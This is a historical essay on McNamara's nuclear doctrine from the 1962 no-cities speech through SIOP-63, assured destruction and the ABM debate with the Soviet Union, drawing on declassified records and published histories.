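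The wording changed in at least one place between the secret and public versions. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) quotes McNamara as telling NATO ministers in 1962 that "nuclear superiority" and a strategy of controlled response together gave hope of minimizing damage. At Ann Arbor he credited "nuclear strength", and the hope became "some hope". Somebody probably noticed how "superiority" would sound in a speech about destroying the enemy's weapons. McNamara can't have been protecting a secret, since Gilpatric had already used the word in public.

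### What McNamara offered, and to whom

McNamara told the graduates that he wanted to discuss the problems of the community binding the United States to Western Europe, and he spent most of the address on them. He argued for central control of nuclear weapons and for stronger conventional armies. He dismissed "relatively weak national nuclear forces" aimed at enemy cities as probably unable even to deter. If Moscow thought that such a force might act independently, it would have a reason to destroy the force first, and using the force against a great power's cities would be "tantamount to suicide" for its owner. He called small independent arsenals "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Britain already had a nuclear force, and France was building one.

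Only two short paragraphs of the speech dealt with how the United States would fight the Soviet Union. In the first, McNamara said that the country had decided to approach nuclear war, "to the extent feasible", much as it had approached earlier wars. The main objective would be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". In the second, he said that the alliance could hold back enough weapons, even after a massive surprise attack, to destroy an enemy society "if driven to it". This, he said, gave "a possible opponent" the strongest imaginable incentive not to strike "our own cities".

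The Joint Chiefs' history calls this an appeal for Soviet reciprocity, but McNamara never stated it as a bargain. Listeners had to infer that Soviet cities would be safe for as long as American ones were. In this passage, he did not explain whether "our own cities" included Paris and London, whether a base on the edge of a city counted as part of it, or what would happen if one Soviet warhead hit a city by mistake.

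McNamara also left open who would use nuclear weapons first. He spoke of "a nuclear war stemming from a major attack on the Alliance", which could be an invasion by Soviet tanks. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* summarizes the doctrine as a response to a nuclear attack, which is narrower than what he said. In an interview that December, he confirmed that the United States would use "all weapons" to defend Berlin if it had to. So the United States might well use nuclear weapons first, against Soviet missiles and bombers.

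The possibility that both sides would spare cities was part of the doctrine's value to NATO. Massive retaliation depended on Soviet leaders believing that a president would sacrifice New York for Berlin. If both sides could be expected to spare cities, he would risk less by defending Berlin, and his promise to do so would be easier to believe. But this gave Soviet leaders a reason to reject the offer in peacetime even if they meant to observe it in war, since agreeing to limits in advance would have made American nuclear threats more credible. A Soviet rejection was therefore cheap talk, like the American promise, which was open to Aumann's objection that a government will make it whatever it intends.

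### SIOP-63: the plan behind the speech

McNamara had started to change the war plan more than a year before he spoke. His staff called the existing plan, SIOP-62, a "spasm", and in March 1961 he asked the Joint Chiefs for a doctrine that would allow controlled responses and pauses for negotiation. They replied in April that this was not feasible before the mid-1960s and that trying it at once "could gravely weaken the current deterrent posture". That August, four of the five chiefs supported a strategy aimed at cities. The exception, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, had led the firebombing of Japanese cities in 1945. He wanted to attack Soviet forces because he thought doing so might decide whether the United States survived.

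In this case, employment policy changed before declaratory policy. New guidance reached the planners in Omaha on October 30, 1961, six months before the Athens meeting. The Joint Chiefs flew out to hear the finished plan on June 18, 1962, two days after the Ann Arbor speech, and promptly approved it. SIOP-63 took effect on August 1.

Burr (2007), in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, describes a plan built from three tasks. The first was to destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, and the second was to destroy their other military forces, in both cases leaving out targets in urban areas. The third covered cities and industry, together with the military forces and government controls located among them. Planners combined the tasks into five attack options, two of them pre-emptive and three for use once there was warning of an enemy attack. Njolstad gives a finer breakdown of the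 targets into five classes:

1. Strategic nuclear forces, meaning missile sites, bomber bases and submarine bases
2. Other military forces and resources away from cities
3. Military forces and resources near cities
4. Command and control centers and systems
5. Urban and industrial targets, if an all-out war required their destruction

A president could also withhold attacks on China or on any of the Soviet satellites, which answered the complaint that SIOP-62 treated the communist countries as a single enemy. The guidance called for a reserve that could threaten cities later in the war. According to the Strategic Air Command's history, it also exempted national-level military controls from the first task. The reason was probably McNamara's belief, which Njolstad describes, that someone on the Soviet side had to stay in control of the weapons if the two governments were to negotiate an end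 to the war. The exemption apparently did not last, since the National Security Archive's account of the plan around 1971 lists high-level military and political control centers among the targets of the first task.

A Soviet official who believed McNamara would therefore have been right about the order of priorities but wrong about much else. The United States did have options to strike weapons first and spare cities, which it had lacked under SIOP-62.

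| What McNamara said or implied at Ann Arbor | What SIOP-63 provided |
|---|---|
| The main objective is the enemy's forces, not his population | Options limited to military targets outside cities, though even the smallest would kill tens of millions |
| The United States keeps a reserve able to destroy the enemy's society | A reserve, plus a goal of "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities |
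| The United States is responding to a major attack | Two of the five options were pre-emptive |
| A central authority controls the campaign throughout | Planners expected communications to fail or to be badly damaged |

Njolstad explains that so many people would have died because even the most selective option meant launching hundreds of warheads, and people lived near the bases. The planners made this worse by requiring a 90 percent expectation of severe damage to each nuclear site, which according to Burr meant assigning several weapons to many of the aim points. In the full plan, about 80 weapons would have fallen on greater Moscow. The options also grew with the arsenal. By 1971 the pre-emptive strike on nuclear forces alone took some 3,200 weapons, almost as many as the entire force had carried under SIOP-62.

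Pentagon officials had estimated what the distinction was worth in lives four months before the speech. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) projected deaths in a war that began with a Soviet first strike and no warning. These are its preliminary figures, in millions:

| Targets | American deaths | West European deaths | Soviet deaths |
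|---|---|---|---|
| Military and urban-industrial | 75 | 115 | 65 |
| Military only, with weapons exploding at ground level | 56 | 85 | 21 |

Sparing cities would have saved 19 million Americans and 30 million West Europeans, only about a quarter of those who would otherwise have died on the Western side. Soviet deaths would have fallen by two-thirds. Fallout would have caused much of the remaining death toll. To destroy a missile in an underground silo, an attacker has to explode a weapon at ground level, which throws up radioactive debris that drifts over towns nobody aimed at.

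The reserve was also weaker than McNamara's listeners might have thought. In June 1962 the only intercontinental missiles in service were the liquid-fueled Atlas and Titan, which planners had to commit to fast strikes on Soviet nuclear forces. According to the Joint Chiefs' history, solid-fueled Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines could not qualify as a protected reserve until September 1963.

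McNamara's own advisers disagreed about when a controlled response would be possible. A National Security Council subcommittee reported in December 1961 that it would have to wait until the late 1960s and would be incomplete even then. It would need highly survivable and accurate weapons, a command system that kept working during a nuclear war, good intelligence, rapid damage assessment, and defenses able to ensure the nation's survival. Charles Hitch, the Pentagon's comptroller, and his analysts put the date at mid-1963, largely because they assigned protected missiles to many of the urban-industrial targets that the subcommittee had assigned to vulnerable bombers. On either estimate, the forces could not yet reliably do what McNamara was describing.

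The planning staff also had doubts. In passages that Burr quotes from its history, the staff observed that nobody could know whether the Soviets would accept McNamara's reasoning "and fashion their plans accordingly". Central control would probably be "seriously degraded if not completely destroyed", because communications were vulnerable. Field commanders, who had authority to launch in those circumstances, would then have had to improvise.

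### Could the Soviet Union have accepted?

To take up the offer, Soviet commanders would have needed weapons accurate enough to hit a base without hitting the city beside it, and protected well enough to survive an American attack. The Joint Chiefs had told McNamara in 1961 that neither country had the necessary capabilities. Both lacked adequate missile warning, protected command posts and a secure second-strike force. The Soviet Union was much worse off because it had few missiles, most of them exposed. Commanders who expected to lose those missiles within the hour would have had strong reason to fire them first, at whatever the United States valued most.

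McNamara conceded most of this in the December interview, with the journalist Stewart Alsop of the *Saturday Evening Post*. The article survives in CIA files because Grogan (1962), an assistant to the agency's director, sent it to the deputy director. McNamara told Alsop that a war confined to military targets was most likely when both sides could survive a first strike and retaliate selectively. He thought that for the time being a Soviet attack would probably hit bases and cities together, because the Soviets would have nothing left for a second attack. When asked whether the Soviet Union would acquire a secure force of its own, he gave an answer that Alsop summarized as "the sooner, the better". Some officers, especially in the Air Force, disagreed. McNamara had therefore made his offer before the Soviets had the forces they would need to accept it.

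Another difficulty was that a large, accurate force aimed at missiles is what a country would build if it meant to strike first. Njolstad notes that first and second strikes against weapons required the same forces, and that Soviet analysts had no objective test for telling which purpose the forces served. Because missiles are most valuable as targets before launch, a government that wanted to limit damage to itself had a reason to strike early.

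Alsop put this to McNamara, who answered that his words "meant exactly the opposite". McNamara said that a country sure it could retaliate was under no pressure to pre-empt, and that "we really never think in those terms". The first part of that answer is somewhat persuasive. Alsop explained that destroying nine-tenths of the Soviet missiles and bombers would still leave enough to ruin the major cities of Europe and America. He also reported that the Soviet Union's hundredth long-range missile had become operational only weeks before. Even a strike that left ten of those missiles would have been a desperate gamble for any president.

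The claim never to think in those terms was untrue. SIOP-63 contained two pre-emptive options. During the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen had also proposed replacing SIOP-62 with a small, well-coordinated surprise attack meant to disable the Soviet Union's intercontinental forces. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarizes his proposal. American planners did define pre-emption narrowly, as a launch in response to "unequivocal strategic warning" of an impending attack. But for that definition to reassure Soviet leaders, they would have had to trust American intelligence officers to identify such warning correctly.

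Fallout shelters raised the same problem. Alsop reported best estimates that, without them, fallout alone could kill more than 70 million Americans even if the war spared every city. A serious shelter program might cut deaths to around 10 percent of the population. McNamara agreed that shelters mattered, and Alsop expected him to press Congress for them. But together with superior missiles and plans to destroy Soviet weapons, shelters could easily have looked to a Soviet analyst like preparation for starting a war.

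### The Soviet answers

Khrushchev's first recorded reaction came in private, at a meeting of the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, on July 1, 1962. The Joint Chiefs' history quotes him as saying, "Not targeting cities—how aggressive!" He suspected that the Americans wanted to get people used to the idea that nuclear war would come, and to prepare the way for a larger arsenal. "How many bombs do they need?" he asked. These remarks show that he didn't take the speech as an offer, and they are better evidence than any public reply because he had no American audience to impress.

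Khrushchev attacked the speech on July 10, before an international peace congress in Moscow. He accused McNamara of trying to make nuclear war acceptable by giving it rules, and argued that the rules would protect nobody because military bases stand in and around large cities. The Joint Chiefs had made the same point to McNamara a year earlier, saying that military targets were intermingled with everything else and that nuclear weapons were not selective enough to separate them. That October, during the missile crisis, the U.S. Air Force dispersed bombers to civilian airfields close to major American cities.

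Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the Soviet general staff, answered McNamara in the army newspaper *Red Star* on July 19, under the title "A Suicidal Strategy". He argued that a plan to win by destroying the enemy's forces makes sense only for a country that intends to strike first. *Military Strategy*, a book by a group of officers that Sokolovsky edited and that came out the same year, describes a war in which Soviet missiles would strike the enemy's nuclear weapons, government and industry at the same time, with no pause for bargaining. The officers must have written most of it before the Ann Arbor speech, so it reflects existing Soviet doctrine rather than a response to McNamara.

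The need for propaganda explains some of this, and Soviet leaders also had an incentive to deny that any nuclear war could stay limited. But the private statements agree with the public ones, and both match what Soviet forces could do in 1962. Soviet officers' statements decades later about fearing an American first strike are separate evidence, as is the report that Soviet agents stole American war plans.

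### Did the speeches lead to the missiles in Cuba?

Khrushchev and his colleagues approved putting medium-range missiles in Cuba in late May, about three weeks before McNamara spoke publicly at Ann Arbor, so the speech could at most have confirmed Khrushchev in a decision he had already made. Alsop likewise judged from the speed of the work that the 4,000 Soviet technicians must have begun training by May or earlier. Some accounts of the missile crisis nonetheless list the speech among its causes, on the view that Khrushchev heard a threat of a disarming first strike and sent the missiles as the quickest way to restore the balance. The Athens speech did come before the decision, but only by weeks, and it was secret.

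Gilpatric's speech is a better candidate. While Washington believed in the missile gap, Khrushchev could get some of the benefits of a large missile force without building one. Gilpatric told him that Washington no longer believed in it. Khrushchev already had shorter-range missiles that could reach American cities from Cuba, and moving some there was much faster than building intercontinental ones. Alsop's Pentagon sources added that the United States had no missile warning system facing Cuba, so an attack from there could have caught the bombers on the ground.

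The speech's influence is harder to judge. Khrushchev had always known that he was behind, and the American buildup would have troubled him even without the speech. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and resented the American missiles in Turkey, while Alsop thought that he wanted leverage over Berlin. At most, the evidence supports the claim that Gilpatric made an existing problem more urgent. If so, the speech succeeded in changing what Soviet leaders believed, and they responded by taking a greater risk.

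### The retreat

The speech caused what Kaufmann called "a tremendous storm of disagreement" in London and Paris. Neither the British nor the French could match Soviet forces, so each relied on the threat to destroy some Soviet cities, which McNamara had just called suicidal. Other European governments worried more broadly about the American guarantee, which they believed deterred Moscow because any invasion would bring a full nuclear response. If the Americans now preferred the least damaging option, Njolstad explains, Moscow might conclude that the risk of attacking was acceptable. Kennedy was embarrassed, and McNamara began to back away.

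In December McNamara told Alsop that "in some ways the press overplayed that part of the speech". He said he had qualified it carefully and had made clear that sparing cities was "only one of a series of options". He had said "to the extent feasible" and mentioned the reserve, but he had also announced what the country's "principal military objectives" should be, which is hard to read as one option among several. When NATO ministers met in Paris later that month, he and Rusk both stressed conventional forces, according to a State Department summary. In a much later interview with the National Security Archive, McNamara said he had introduced flexible response at the Athens meeting, and traced it to his early conclusion that nuclear weapons had no military use except to deter an opponent from using them.

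Allied anger was only part of the reason. By the summer of 1962, McNamara had begun to doubt that Soviet leaders shared his view of how to fight a nuclear war, and he worried that the doctrine could backfire. Soviet leaders might be more willing to launch an all-out attack if they expected a limited reply, or they might use their missiles early if they feared losing them. The Soviet Union was meanwhile putting missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, so a force able to destroy them would have to keep growing.

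The Air Force cited the no-cities doctrine in support of requests for more Minuteman missiles and a new supersonic bomber. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force at first wanted several thousand Minutemen, then came down to 2,000, and found the final figure of 1,000 very hard to accept. When Kennedy sent Arthur Goldberg, the secretary of labor, to settle strikes at the missile sites, Air Force officers lobbied him so effectively that he went to the president to argue that McNamara was wrong. This pressure probably mattered most to McNamara, because a target list that grows with every Soviet missile sets no upper limit on what the United States should buy. In 1963 he told Congress that he did not believe the country could win a nuclear war "in the normal meaning of the word".

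McNamara's retreat from his public statements "didn't change anything internally", in Kaufmann's words, and the war plan, SIOP-63, continued to shape American targeting until the mid-1970s. According to Njolstad, Bundy explained that McNamara found it easier to control what the Air Force bought if he did not also challenge how it chose its targets. Senior officers had to work out what McNamara believed. General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in 1964, had his staff gather McNamara's "fragmented" remarks into a single statement, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, and print it in fifty numbered copies.

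## Assured destruction: a declared standard of how much is enough

By the autumn of 1963 McNamara was judging the strategic budget by a new test: whether the forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack could still destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. He called that ability "assured destruction". Unlike the offer at Ann Arbor, the test did not depend on Soviet cooperation. It also set an upper limit, because once the surviving forces could do the required damage, any additional missiles needed a different justification.

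### How much damage

McNamara defined the required damage in his posture statements to Congress and in secret memoranda he sent to the president with his budget proposals. He changed the figures several times.

| Date | Document | Share of Soviet population | Share of Soviet industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1963 | Memorandum to the president | 30% (68 million people) | 50% |
| December 1964 | Memorandum to the president | 25% (55 million people) | More than two-thirds |
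| December 1966 | Draft memorandum on missile defense | About 20–30% | 50% |
| January 1968 | Posture statement | 20–25% | 50% |

In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, the budget director, Kermit Gordon, repeated the 1963 definition, which also required destroying 150 cities, the Soviet government, and its military controls. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would be enough. He thought it reasonable to assume that his new figures would mean the end of the Soviet Union "as a national society". The 1966 draft counted only the effects of blast and radiation, not fire.

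Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, later described the final percentages as McNamara's judgment, which the president, Congress and "apparently" the public accepted, according to the passage in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. They did not present the percentages as a finding about what Soviet leaders feared. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and one-fifth of its projected 1972 population was about 49 million. A much smaller threat might have deterred Soviet leaders just as well.

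### Why about 400 warheads

The Systems Analysis Office calculated how many warheads would have to arrive to do this damage. Analysts counted in one-megaton equivalents because the area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its yield, at roughly the two-thirds power. An eight-megaton weapon therefore counts as four and a 50-kiloton weapon as about 0.14.

Enthoven and Smith printed the results in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, and McNamara had used the same figures in his posture statements. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

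| One-megaton equivalents delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry | Deaths per additional warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 370,000 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 150,000 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 110,000 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 55,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 33,000 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 18,000 |

An attacker who starts with the largest cities soon runs out of large cities. Soviet factories were concentrated in relatively few places, so the first 100 warheads destroy more than half of industry, and the 1,200 after the first 400 add only one percentage point. Deaths level off more slowly. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads kills another 22 million people, though the added warheads each kill half as many people as the ones just before them. The choice of 400 therefore rests more on the industrial figures than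 on the death figures, which don't level off sharply at that point.

The 1968 standard required fewer than 400 warheads. Interpolating between the table's rows gives roughly 180 to 290 warheads for 20 to 25 percent of the population, and industrial damage at that level is already well above one-half.

Military men had reached similar numbers before McNamara did. Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* compares his 400 with a 1957 estimate of 232 warheads by Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, and a 1960 estimate of "a few hundred" missiles by General Maxwell Taylor. Fewer than 15 submarines could have carried Burke's 232 warheads, but he asked for 45, with 29 always deployed, so that enough would survive an attack. The disagreements were mainly about how many weapons the country had to buy to ensure that enough warheads reached their targets.

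### A ceiling on what the services could ask for

For the second step, McNamara calculated damage twice, once with "expected" and once with "pessimistic" assumptions about both sides' forces. Gordon attached the results for 1969 to his memorandum. Each cell gives the share of the Soviet population that an American second strike would kill, then the share of industry it would destroy.

| Minuteman missiles in the force | Expected | Pessimistic |
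|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50%, 57% | 17%, 30% |
| 950 | 69%, 82% | 29%, 50% |
| 1,200 | 71%, 89% | 32%, 53% |
| 1,400 | 72%, 90% | 33%, 54% |

Under expected assumptions, the country's other missiles and its bombers could meet the standard without any Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic assumptions, 950 Minutemen came within a percentage point of it. Gordon used this to argue for a slower program than McNamara's, one that would cut $571 million from the spending authority in the next budget. He expected others to object that McNamara had already gone well below the Air Force's request, and that Congress and the public would resist a budget with no further buildup.

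Another official had reviewed McNamara's earlier draft of August 31, and the Office of the Historian has published his comments. He noted that the pessimistic case combined six unfavorable contingencies, and that if each had an even chance, all six would occur together one time in 64. That calculation assumes the six were independent. Some were probably linked, since a Soviet government that spent heavily on missile defense might well spend heavily on missiles too. But an even chance was also a generous estimate for each "worst case."

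He then compared three years of budgets. McNamara justified the planned missile force in 1961 as a means of controlled attack on Soviet forces, in 1962 as a means of limiting damage to the United States, and in 1963 as a means of assured destruction. The planned totals in those years were 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972 missiles. The official suspected that these were the lowest numbers the services would accept. He predicted that if he pressed his objections, Enthoven would change the rationale and keep the figures.

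The August draft gives some support to his suspicion. It defined assured destruction only as destroying a "sufficient" fraction of Soviet people and industry. It estimated that a force with 1,200 Minutemen, the number McNamara wanted, would kill 30 percent of the population and destroy 51 percent of industry under pessimistic assumptions. In November, McNamara gave the president a standard of 30 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. It looks as though McNamara fitted the standard to a force he had already chosen, though the match may be a coincidence.

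A standard chosen in this way can still stop the next increase, as the 1964 memorandum shows. The services had proposed strategic programs costing more than $46 billion over five years, including a new bomber, a new interceptor aircraft and a missile defense system. McNamara recommended about $27 billion. He argued that once the country had assured destruction, it should buy more offensive weapons only if they limited damage to the United States, and that each addition would limit damage less than the one before. The Soviet Union could also cancel the benefit by adding missiles, which would cost substantially less than the American defenses.

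The planned Minuteman force then shrank. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara* discusses an analysis by McNamara that found a cut of 200 missiles acceptable. The force reached 1,000 missiles in April 1967 and stayed there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1966 digest of McNamara's views shows the effect on spending. Between fiscal years 1962 and 1967, annual spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion, while the total defense budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The digest acknowledges that the Vietnam War explains some of that shift.

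The chiefs never disputed that the country needed assured destruction. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary* of its volume on the period, they took it for granted that the country should also have an assured ability to limit damage by attacking Soviet forces. McNamara had seemed to agree with them at Ann Arbor, and the Air Force had been using his words to justify its requests. In 1963 he therefore told the Air Force privately that his counterforce language was a guide to using weapons, not buying them (McConnell, 1985, *Shifts in Soviet Views on the Proper Focus of Military Development*). From then on, assured destruction governed how many weapons the country bought and the older counterforce doctrine still governed where it aimed them, although Moscow heard mostly about assured destruction.

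### The argument against missile defense

The 1963 reviewer saw some advantage in a smaller missile force if Washington explicitly told Soviet leaders that it was reducing its goals. He doubted that they would notice or care without such a message.

By late 1966 the Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs wanted an American system, Nike-X, with local defenses for 25 cities, and for the first time since 1959 Congress had appropriated money to prepare for production. In the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), McNamara advised Johnson against deploying Nike-X.

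McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union had "essentially the same requirement" for an assured destruction force as the United States. If an American defense threatened that force, he reasoned, Soviet leaders would add missiles until they could do as much damage as before. The United States would then be no safer, and both countries would have paid for the extra weapons. He told colleagues that each might spend $30 billion to $40 billion.

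The best evidence for this prediction was American behavior. As a hedge against a full Soviet ABM system, the Pentagon was already speeding up the Poseidon submarine missile and had decided to put three separately aimed warheads on each Minuteman III. It was also spending about $1.2 billion over five or six years on devices to help warheads get through defenses. Yet the Moscow system looked weak. McNamara expected it to have 96 launchers by 1970 or 1971, costing at least $15 million per missile and launcher, and American analysts doubted that its mechanically steered radars could handle even that many. He thought most Soviet spending on air defense had been wasted in the same way, since about 85 percent of American bombers could have penetrated it.

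Soviet officials had heard the argument from others before McNamara made it to them in person. In early 1967 the British foreign secretary told Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that defensive weapons would lead to more offensive ones. Kosygin replied that he "fully understood the technicalities and the cost", according to a record in the National Security Archive's collection. He added that if everyone scrapped their ABM plans, the money would be available for offensive weapons. McNamara could not easily answer this, because his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* for the 1968 budget had recently proposed spending $3.2 billion over five years on an offensive weapon, Poseidon.

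In March 1967 American officials told NATO that Moscow had agreed to explore limits on both ABM systems and offensive weapons (*NAC ABM Briefing*, 1967), but no date for talks followed.

### Glassboro, June 1967

Kosygin came to the United Nations in June 1967 to speak about the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, and Johnson met him at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) describes the meeting as the first time the United States argued to Soviet leaders for limiting missile defenses as well as offensive weapons.

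Benjamin Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* is the fullest summary of the discussion. On the morning of June 23, Johnson asked for ABM talks, and Kosygin answered that tension came from the development of offensive weapons "beyond reason", not from ABM systems. At lunch Johnson called on McNamara, who urged limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin said he could agree if McNamara would consider the whole arms race, offense and defense together, and McNamara replied that he was proposing just that.

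Kosygin also complained about a recent speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones. He saw this as a "commercial approach" and said in the afternoon that it still shocked him. McNamara thought defenses could never win the race because they cost more than offensive weapons. Kosygin heard an American recommending missiles that kill people over missiles that protect them because the first kind cost less. Time's *Foreign Relations* reported that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, who was also at the lunch, answered that the Soviet Union needed an ABM network for protection against American missiles.

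A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the talk and dates the talk to June 25. It almost certainly took place on June 23, because the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a detailed record of the June 25 lunch, shows only Johnson and Kosygin speaking.

At that second lunch Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin asked in return how the United States could cut its military spending while it was spending more than $20 billion on the war in Vietnam alone. When Johnson repeated his question, Kosygin said again that the Americans seemed to want talks only about defensive systems, and Johnson again denied it. Kosygin offered to come back from Moscow with a delegation of experts if Johnson really wanted to discuss disarmament, but he saw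 no real prospect of progress until the fighting in Vietnam stopped and the conflict in the Middle East was settled.

Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, could not understand why Kosygin kept missing the point about offensive weapons, so he asked Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. He reported the answer in an August 4 letter to Rusk, which is in the National Security Archive's collection. Dobrynin thought Johnson had made a mistake by having McNamara speak before so many people, because the audience had inhibited him. He had found McNamara much more convincing in private. Thompson added that the lunch had broken up before McNamara was finished. Dobrynin also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the issue for a long time, and that opponents of an agreement had used technical arguments no diplomat could dispute. Thompson took these opponents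 to be the Soviet military.

If Dobrynin was right, Kosygin may have understood McNamara but been unable to agree with him in front of colleagues during that debate. His answer to the British makes this more likely than confusion.

### San Francisco, September 1967

McNamara made the argument publicly on September 18, 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco that Johnson had vetted. He defined assured destruction as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". In *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), a partial text of the speech, he insists that the capability must be both real and believed, and promises an attacker "the certainty of suicide".

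He supported the threat by listing the country's 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 41 submarines with 656 more launchers, and about 600 long-range bombers. He said the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, and that 400 of these would kill more than one-third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. His estimate of deaths is a little above Enthoven and Smith's 30 percent, probably because the real weapons were larger than one megaton.

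Soviet leaders had good reason to believe the core of this message, because a government that has just lost its cities has an obvious motive to retaliate, and Soviet intelligence could count American missile silos and submarines. The message also contained a reassurance. McNamara believed that the Soviet Union was probably not seeking a first-strike capability, the ability to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces, and he said it could not get one in any case. In his last posture statement, which Njolstad quotes, he warned Americans to be "under no illusion" that measures to limit damage could change the two societies' vulnerability to each other.

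If 400 weapons were enough, a Soviet reader of the inventory might wonder what the other 1,800 on alert were for. McNamara justified them by saying that a planner must assume "a worst plausible case" about the enemy's capabilities and intentions. But a Soviet planner who followed the same rule would have to assume that the other 1,800 were aimed at his missiles, and build more missiles in response. McNamara's rule was therefore part of the arms race he was warning against.

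He also used the speech to announce a "thin" American ABM system, which would cost about $5 billion and which he presented as a defense against China. He had opposed ABM systems for years and had told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full one. Time's *The Missing Card* reported that some critics attacked the decision as far too little and others as much too much. He was thus telling Moscow that missile defenses were futile while announcing that his own government would build one.

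### Did Soviet leaders learn the lesson?

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each site. Neither could defend its whole territory, so each accepted that the other could destroy it. Some Americans concluded that McNamara had taught Soviet leaders how deterrence works.

The case for this view begins with the shift in the Soviet position. In 1967 Gromyko was defending ABM systems as protection, and five years later his government signed a treaty that allowed it only a token defense. In between, the Americans made their argument at a summit, in public and through Dobrynin. When Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, an American radio correspondent said that credit for the breakthrough "certainly must go" to McNamara and recalled his attack on the "mad momentum" of the arms race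 (the script is reproduced as *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, 2016). American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* says he made it his mission to convert both leaderships, and Njolstad finds his conclusions about missile defense "enshrined" in the treaty.

Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to sign. They were paying heavily for a defense of Moscow that American analysts expected a large attack to overwhelm, while the Americans were developing better radars and faster interceptors. A government in that position would gladly give up a weak system to stop a stronger one, whatever it thought about mutual vulnerability. The timing also fits this explanation. When Washington asked for talks in early 1967, the Soviet Union still had far fewer intercontinental missiles, and its leaders put off talks by linking arms control to Vietnam and the Middle East, as the Office of the Historian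 describes. They agreed in 1968, with neither dispute settled, when their missile force was approaching the size of the American one. By then, limits on offensive weapons would have preserved near equality rather than an American lead. In 1972 they got the limits on offensive missiles that Kosygin had asked for at Glassboro, in an interim agreement signed together with the treaty.

The treaty cannot settle the question, because the Soviet government would have signed it whether or not it had been converted. Soviet behavior that the treaty did not control is better evidence, and it counts against the teaching view. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow, continued to invest in air defense and shelters, and later built large missiles able to attack American silos. Soviet generals' later accounts of how they regarded mutual vulnerability are further evidence.

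Self-interest therefore explains most of what happened, though American arguments may still have helped in a narrower way. Dobrynin described Soviet officials who wanted an agreement but were losing technical arguments to the military. McNamara's case against defenses would have given these officials arguments for a position they already held.

### The war plan in force

While McNamara was explaining how few weapons deterrence required, the planners in Omaha still used the targeting guidance behind SIOP-63. In 1968, according to Njolstad, they aimed only 7 percent of the country's intercontinental missiles, or roughly 70, at cities and industry. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, renamed assured destruction "strategic sufficiency" in 1971 but changed little else.

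According to the NSSM 169 working group's 1973 report, published by the Office of the Historian, the plan's stated objective in a general nuclear war was still victory over the Soviet bloc, followed by a peace that favored the United States. Planners often measured success by how many strategic weapons each side would have left. The guidance emphasized large attacks on Soviet nuclear forces to limit damage to the United States, together with attacks on the industry that supported the Soviet war effort. The SIOP offered five options, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads in versions recent at the time.

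The 2,500 weapons were more than six times the 400 in McNamara's speech, but McNamara counted only large weapons that reached their targets. The 2,500 included weapons that would fail or be shot down, and by 1973 many American warheads were far smaller than a megaton. The difference in purpose matters more than the difference in number. A president who had learned about nuclear strategy from McNamara's speeches would have expected a force meant to punish an attack on his country, but would have found a plan for winning a war.

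The declaration was not exactly false. McNamara's standard set how much destruction the surviving forces had to be able to inflict, without committing them to strike cities first. Njolstad points out that a small part of the arsenal could meet the standard, so aiming most of the missiles elsewhere did not contradict it. With the reserve and the attacks on industry, a full-scale war would also have destroyed Soviet society much as he described. McNamara also had a practical reason to leave the plan alone, because it gave a president more choice than SIOP-62 had.

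A Soviet leader who took assured destruction as a description of the American war plan would nonetheless have made a dangerous mistake. He would have expected the Americans to wait for an attack and then retaliate against cities, so he would have thought it safe to leave his missiles in their silos during a crisis. The actual plan included pre-emptive attacks on those silos. If he had known this, he would have had more reason to launch early, which was the danger McNamara said he wanted to reduce.

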